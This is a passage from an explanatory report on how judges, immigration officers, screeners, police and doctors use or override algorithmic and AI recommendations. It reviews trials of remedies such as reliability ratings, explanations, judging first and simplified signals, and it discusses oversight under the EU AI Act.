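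Some evidence from outside Kentucky supports this explanation. Albright cites a news report that New York City judges often said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man on low bail committed a deadly crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American courts, reports that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This suggests that judges value scores as protection from blame. But a judge who decides first and then looks for a supporting score has not been influenced by it, so the interviews are weaker evidence that scores change decisions.

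Court records contain judges' decisions but not their thinking, so other explanations remain possible. Judges had to give a reason for going against the recommendation, so agreeing was slightly easier. Some may have believed they should do as the legislature asked, whether or not anyone would blame them. The law was also about 150 pages long. Albright excluded offences for which it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, but any other provision that favoured low- and moderate-risk defendants would look like an effect of the recommendation.

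The recommendation may also have given judges some information. A "moderate" rating means only that a defendant is riskier than some people and less risky than others. A judge who learned that the state wanted moderate-risk defendants to go without money bail might have concluded that they were safer than the rating suggested. This could explain part of the change near the line between moderate and high risk, but it cannot easily explain the change for defendants who were plainly low-risk.

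### More lenient bail, nearly the same number in jail

Megan Stevenson studied the same reform earlier, using more than a million cases, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She also found that judges significantly changed how they set bail. But the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased somewhat.

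The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Albright counts whether the judge asked for money, while Stevenson's finding about jail counts whether the defendant got out. Many people pay their bail and are released. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, 31 avoid money bail before the reform and 46 after it. If 10 of the additional 15 would have paid anyway, only five more people leave jail.

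In Kentucky, the pretrial officer also told the court when a defendant had not paid within 24 hours, and the judge could then ease the terms. Some defendants whom the recommendation helped at the first decision would therefore have got out a day later even without it. Albright analyses only first decisions, and the data end in June 2013, so the study provides little evidence of how long the effect lasted.

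In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". In Kentucky, the effects also depended on how many defendants could afford bail. A reform can therefore greatly change what judges order but barely change how many people are in jail.

### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. The agency then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. According to a court declaration published by NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group in New York, the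 tool had apparently lost the ability to recommend release on bond earlier, in about February 2015.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after the 2017 change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

This effect is large, but the recommendations may not account for all of it, because the agency changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Officers therefore began to see different predictions as well as different recommendations, and Hausman acknowledges that the data cannot show how much of the fall came from each. In Kentucky, by contrast, the predictions stayed the same.

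When ICE began recommending detention for nearly everyone, "detain" became a weaker sign of risk. If predicted risks run evenly from 0 to 100% and "detain" applies to the riskiest 60 people out of 100, their average risk is 70%. If it applies to the riskiest 90, the average is 55%. Officers who knew that the message now covered many more people, and who cared only about risk, should have overridden it more often, but the override rate rose only slightly.

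One possible reason is that officers did not realise how far the threshold had moved, and so misread the recommendations. Another is that they understood the change and took it as an instruction to detain more people. The second reason fits the agency's structure, since ICE officers answer to supervisors, who became more likely after the change to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Even before the change, officers overrode advice to release well over half of the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges are so unwilling to override advice to detain, and suggests the officers' lack of independence may be the cause.

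HSToday, a trade publication, reports on an inspector general's audit which found that ICE released about 3% of the 339,478 people whom a tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The auditors examined 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them. An officer who expects such an audit has a reason, unrelated to the tool's accuracy, to follow its recommendations.

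### Judges who override the algorithm

Frequent overrides of an algorithm are not a mistake if the person picks the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges pick the right cases in a large mid-Atlantic city with a long-standing risk assessment. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

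An algorithm would release some of the people whom a judge detained, and there is no record of what those people would have done if released. To reach this result, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate it. They used the fact that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more people than others.

In an invented example, an algorithm recommends releasing every defendant whose risk score is below some cut-off. Among judges who release 80% of these defendants, 14% of those released miss a court date or face a new arrest. Among judges who release 90%, the figure is 16%. If that trend continues, it would be 18% under the algorithm, which would release them all. A judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm, but sees 21% of those released miss court or face a new arrest, has chosen worse than the algorithm by 3 percentage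 points.

Angelova and colleagues repeat the estimate for many cut-offs so that they can compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of people. Otherwise, a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm would look less skilled, because releasing more people usually leads to more misconduct. The comparison therefore measures how well judges choose whom to release, but doesn't address how many people they should release.

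On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in different ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes.

This result is hard to explain if the judges were reluctant to override and weighed the evidence correctly, because their overrides should then have improved decisions on average. Many judges probably overrated what they knew, as people did in the fact-checking study described earlier. But release rates also fell sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detain, so the recommendations did affect them. The same judge can be swayed by advice in one case and override it for a poor reason in another.

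The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm differed from the others in their use of private information. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, and they had similar political affiliations and years of experience.

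Less successful judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. More of these judges had worked in law enforcement. The more successful judges made less use of money bail and more use of conditions such as treatment or counselling. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It does not establish that teaching less successful judges to ask about drug use, for example, would make their overrides as good as those of the more successful judges.

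### Showing the tool in half of all cases

A randomised trial can avoid much of this estimation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials called commissioners decide at a first hearing whether a defendant must pay cash bail. Between 2017 and 2019, they received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in about half of the hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made the allocation essentially random. Commissioners could accept, change or ignore the recommendation. In every hearing, they also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

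*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The table shows what happened to defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new criminal activity.

| Decision | Tool shown | Tool not shown |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
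| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on new charges or arrests, which occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data to examine the accuracy of the decisions. The decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the commissioner did not see it and 75.5% when the commissioner did, a difference of about one decision in 18. Seeing the recommendation did not reduce the rate of mistakes.

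Randomisation lets researchers compare mistakes even though nobody knows what people with cash bail would have done without it. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group. Without the tool, a commissioner releases 75 without cash bail, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 15 do not. With the tool, the commissioner releases 70 without cash bail, of whom 58 stay out of trouble and 12 do not. Mistaken releases have fallen by three. Because the groups were chosen at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released without cash bail. Two fewer of these people were released that way in the second group, so unnecessary cash bail has risen by two. The tool has prevented one mistake overall, although the total in each group remains unknown.

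Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, for missed court dates and violent crime, following the tool in every case would have produced significantly more mistakes than the commissioner made with or without it. The tool too often recommended cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed a violent crime, so the commissioner was right to keep overriding it.

A difference in method may explain why this seems to contradict the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as Dane County wrote them. A tool that ranks defendants well can still give bad advice if its cut-off is too high or too low. The tools may also differ in quality. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores in Dane County missed court only modestly more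 often than people with low ones.

Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the tool changed no outcomes because of this weak ranking and because bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If so, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented very little misconduct.

A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how the tool could influence a decision without clearly improving it. The prosecutor wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date, and the defence asked for none. The court official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and followed the tool's recommendation of no cash bail. As in the model of extra losses, changing the decision matters little when the case is close.

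The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen. The trial therefore avoided a common gap in court data, which usually omit what judges notice in the courtroom.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 Utah cases, in which judges were much stricter than the tool. When the tool favoured release, judges required cash bail in about 80% of cases if they could not see its output and about 72% if they could (calculated from the published shares). As in Kentucky, lenient advice had a clear effect, but judges still rejected it most of the time. Utah judges received the scores and the recommendation together, as commissioners did in Dane County, so neither trial can separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommended action.

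### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

A computer fault in child welfare let researchers test whether people override an algorithm in the right cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. A tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The county investigates by default when the score is among the highest, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

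De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the tool's early use in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). For a time, a fault made the system miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared how often screeners had followed the right and wrong ones.

The screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after they got the tool, so they were taking the scores into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is better evidence of good judgement than a low rate of agreement with the scores would be.

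The screeners succeeded where people in many of the trials with planted errors did not, perhaps because of the information they had. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history. When the fault caused the system to misread that history, the score could conflict with facts available to them.

A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and these screeners might have found that kind of error harder to notice. If the model gives too little weight to a warning sign, every fact in the file may still look normal. The study also defines a wrong score by comparison with the corrected score, not by what later happened to the child. It shows that experienced staff can catch some errors in ordinary work, but not that their overrides were generally correct.

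### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces that look most similar. This result is a prediction about likeness and does not recommend any action. The person in the picture may not be in the database at all.

*Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, The Washington Post, 2025) examined documents from 23 American police departments that had detailed records of how they used facial recognition software. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules, which required officers to corroborate a match. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

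Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a frame from a security video. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that police had received a document stating in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

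Before the arrest, the police also showed a set of photographs that included Williams's to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft. Her identification added very little evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and she was likely to see the same resemblance when she compared his photograph with her memory of that video. Counting both the match and her identification as evidence resembles the radiologists' double-counting. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based only on a match, or only on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

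Officers who make such arrests may believe that a match identifies the suspect, or they may understand the warning and skip the remaining work because they are busy or want to close the case. The arrest looks the same either way, so the records show that police sometimes treat a lead as an identification, but not why they do.

They also don't establish how often it happens. The Post knew of at least eight people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a match. The error rate would be 8% if police had made 100 arrests after a match, and 0.08% if they had made 10,000. Nobody has the total, because many departments keep no detailed records of their searches. The number eight is also uncertain, because a wrongful arrest usually becomes public only when the case collapses and the person complains, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted.

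## Trials of ways to reduce misreading

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face-recognition match, despite a written warning that the match was only a lead. Randomised trials can show whether such warnings usually fail, which a single arrest can't, because they compare people who received a warning or other remedy with similar people who did not.

A remedy can look successful just because it makes people distrust all advice. In the earlier example, the adviser is right in 90% of cases and the person in 70%, with independent errors. They disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the adviser is right in 27 of those. Suppose the person used to follow the advice every time, and a warning makes them reject it in a random half of the disagreements. This prevents 3 or 4 mistakes but causes 13 or 14 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The warning would still look successful in a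 trial that counted only how often people followed wrong advice.

By the stricter standard of better final decisions, the strongest results come from showing people a reliability rating for each recommendation or a yes-or-no signal with a well-chosen cut-off. Making people judge a case before they see the AI's answer can reduce their acceptance of wrong advice, but in a recent clinical trial it did not lead to better decisions than showing the answer first. European law calls for people to be aware of their own bias, but the effect of this awareness is harder to assess because in several relevant studies every participant had the same training or experience.

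### Rating the advice

Qazi and colleagues followed their trial with 44 AI-trained doctors with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tried to correct what doctors believed about the advice. The 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was based on the average confidence of three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

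The signals improved doctors' decisions and didn't just reduce their reliance on the AI. But the gain is an average over three flawed and three sound recommendations, and the signals may have affected the two kinds differently. If they made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by 15.2 points when it was flawed. If they also made doctors doubt sound advice, and lowered scores by 5 points in those cases, they must have raised scores by 20.2 points when the advice was flawed. With an AI that is wrong in one case out of ten, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.5. A hospital would need to know which pattern was true before it copied the design.

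The traffic light could also be misread. According to the trial's registration, red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant that it was 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the models' average confidence in a recommendation is 80%, the light is red, even though the recommendation is probably right by that estimate. A doctor who took red to mean "probably wrong" would make the same kind of mistake as a judge who misjudges the threshold behind "do not release". Doctors could avoid this mistake by using the number shown beside the light.

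The ratings also gave doctors what was in effect a second opinion from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice rather than a better understanding of the original advice. The rating models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that language models make on their own, because different models can share blind spots.

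Qazi and colleagues tested the overall accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more likely, because in the experiment on guessing ages from faces, general accuracy information changed what people believed about the AI but barely changed how they used it. A doctor also can't use an overall accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to check.

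A high accuracy figure might make people less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a 2022 experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately and put in less effort than those with the weaker AI.

### Explaining the advice

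An explanation could help people judge whether a particular recommendation is sound. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

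| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| AI's main diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right and well explained | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right but badly explained | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
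| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong and badly explained | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over using no AI. It outperformed the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the AI's errors.

The figures for wrong advice support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Compared with radiologists who saw just the diagnosis, those who saw the reasoning repeated wrong, badly explained diagnoses about as often but accepted right, badly explained ones more often. They also had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Radiologists were right about 90% of the time when the AI was right and at most about 70% when it was wrong, so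 the extra correct case could account for between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first looked only at cases where all three formats were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Accuracy there was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage over the other formats. But this check leaves out many cases in which the format could have mattered. They then kept every case and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that this version of the tool improved decisions, but weaker evidence that radiologists learned from the explanations when to distrust it.

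Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses repeated the AI's wrong first choice far more often, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so people stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an ASU News interview with Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes a field experiment in which explanations did help loan evaluators choose what to override. Evaluators who saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation did not override it much more often than those who did not see them, but their overrides were more often right. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Lu does not say how large the effects were. Lu also reports that very frequent disagreement with the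 algorithm made decisions worse, because the algorithm was usually right.

The loan evaluators tended to override the algorithm when the factors it listed seemed to contradict each other or its conclusion. The radiologists had no such contradiction between reasoning and diagnosis to notice, because GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning always led to its diagnosis, and whenever the diagnosis was wrong, so was the reasoning. To catch an error, they had to check the reasoning against the scan. An explanation written to sound coherent may therefore remove the sign that would help people most. This fits a review by Liu and colleagues, which found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

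### Making people aware of their own bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the law calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard it or decide not to use the system in a particular case.

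These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect that summer, postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for systems in the act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and court decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems in Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

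Under Article 14, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but this awareness may not change their decisions. In the calculations based on McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it made little difference to judges who had to see a recommendation, and much more to a doctor who could choose whether to look. If this is right, telling overseers about automation bias will help most where they can act on the knowledge, for example by making their own assessment before they open the AI's. The right not to use the system formally gives overseers such a choice, but it is less useful to a judge who finds the recommendation on the first page of the file.

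Letting people see an AI fail might also make them more careful. But the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study and the participants in Vicente and Matute's often kept following bad advice after seeing evidence against it. Neither study compared people who had seen the AI fail with people who had not, so seeing it fail may still have made participants more careful than they would otherwise have been.

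The effect of training is also unclear, because the trial of 44 AI-trained doctors had no untrained group. Medical schools are already teaching the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised on cases with a chatbot.

Researchers could isolate the effect of awareness by warning half of a group of doctors about over-relying on AI, then testing all of them on right and wrong advice. They could also compare a general warning with a personal one, such as telling a doctor that they accepted eight of the last ten wrong suggestions. Doctors may assume a general warning is about other people, so the personal one could be more useful because it gives them evidence about themselves. They would also need to know how often they had rejected good suggestions.

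### Judging before seeing the advice

Committing to an answer first makes a person think about the case before the AI can influence them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues made this idea prominent after finding that people often accept incorrect AI suggestions, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a method they called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

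More recently, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 they had built with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The system compared its own analysis of a case with the doctor's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote an answer using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. This group's first answers also showed how doctors did without AI.

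| | AI first | Doctor first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | – |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% | – |
| Would use it in their daily work | 96% | 95% | – |

Doctors made better decisions with AI than without it, whether they saw the AI first or later. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

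Doctors who judged first sometimes revised their answers after they saw the AI's analysis. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Doctors can therefore judge first and still use the AI's analysis, though they may learn less from it. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software, which found that suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

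It is still unclear which order is safer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for the doctors. Under those conditions, an order that makes doctors more open to the AI will usually help. In the study of skin diagnoses described earlier, physicians deferred more to a wrong AI when they saw its answer first. Both results make sense if seeing the AI's advice first makes doctors more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If so, the best order depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much the doctor already knows. Testing this would require separate results for right and wrong advice under both orders, which the averages from Everett and colleagues don't provide.

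Doctors who judged first took only 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of them had not followed the instructions in every case, and without them the gap was 92 seconds, or about 15%. Unlike Buçinca's participants, these doctors did not dislike the extra work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, and most doctors in both groups had used generative AI before, so doctors less interested in it might be less patient.

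Having doctors judge first also affected the AI. Doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis often repeated them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice. A hospital could avoid this by recording the doctor's answer but hiding it from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

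### Simplifying or withholding the advice

The remaining approach is to adapt the message to people's habits instead of trying to change those habits. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested advice that was deliberately less detailed. They recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to make hypothetical decisions on real past applications. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one. The AI's score was the probability that the applicant would repay on time.

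| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's exact score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The signal with a cut-off of 50% beat the exact score by 4 points, although it contained less information. The specialists gave the AI too little weight, and the simpler signal partly corrected for this. Suppose a specialist has doubts about an applicant whom the AI scores at 55%. The exact score looks like weak support, so the specialist turns the applicant down. "Above 50%" could mean any score up to 100%, so it looks like stronger support and may change the decision. The simpler signal can do harm when the score is 95%, because the specialist no longer sees how high it is. In this experiment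 the benefit outweighed the harm, and it came mainly from approving applicants who would repay.

The simpler signal was also quicker to use, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about 7% less than the exact score. When specialists could choose, 69 asked for the exact score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal still asked for the exact score, so these choices did not reliably show what worked.

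The experiment also shows that people can understand a cut-off when told what it is. Dreyfuss and Hoong explained each cut-off and how often each message was right. Specialists then treated "above 70%" as a stronger endorsement than "above 30%", and "below 70%" as a weaker warning than "below 30%". No group received the messages without the explanation, so the result doesn't show how far disclosure reduces misreading. It does suggest that a court could usefully tell judges the threshold behind "do not release".

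The 50% cut-off worked under conditions that judges and doctors often don't face. The AI had seen everything in the application, so the specialists had no private information, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The best signal was therefore the AI's own decision, and people who read it as an optimal machine decision were right. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that the AI's own cut-off will often be close to the best one even when people do have private information, if the people who follow the advice are typical and few change their minds when the cut-off moves slightly. These conditions don't hold in McLaughlin and Spiess's main example.

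Someone who followed the AI every time in the loan experiment would have been right in 82% of cases, more than specialists managed under any condition. In the trials by Everett and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues, the AI alone also scored at least as well on average as doctors who used it. A remedy could therefore succeed in all three experiments just by making people agree with the AI more. This helps when the AI is better and people neglect it, but it doesn't show that the remedy would protect them from a bad recommendation. The trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which half of the advice was wrong, and the loan experiment that Lu describes come closer to testing for that protection.

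The best message may also differ from person to person. The 50% signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points compared with no AI, but women's by only 2.6 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cut-off for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average. Harvard SEAS's *AI Recommendations* describes a similar approach that Buçinca and colleagues tested with more than 1,000 participants. Their AI learned to adjust its recommendations to each user, which made people's decisions more accurate.

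A designer can also replace the recommendation with a few selected facts. Guo and Spiess argue that people can check such facts, whereas a language model's summary may contain false statements. They tested the idea only in simulations.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, the design that does best withholds advice only when the algorithm is unsure. To test this design, a court would have to compare judges who always see a recommendation with judges who see "don't know" in those cases. The courts in Dane County and Utah instead hid the whole tool in randomly chosen cases, which measures the tool's overall effect.

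American mortgage lenders already use something similar to a "don't know" recommendation. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe how underwriting systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". "Refer" leaves the decision to the lender. But the category also affects how easily the lender can resell the loan, which gives the lender a reason to reject "Refer" applications that has nothing to do with the borrower's risk. A trial there would measure the effect of that incentive along with the effect of withholding advice.
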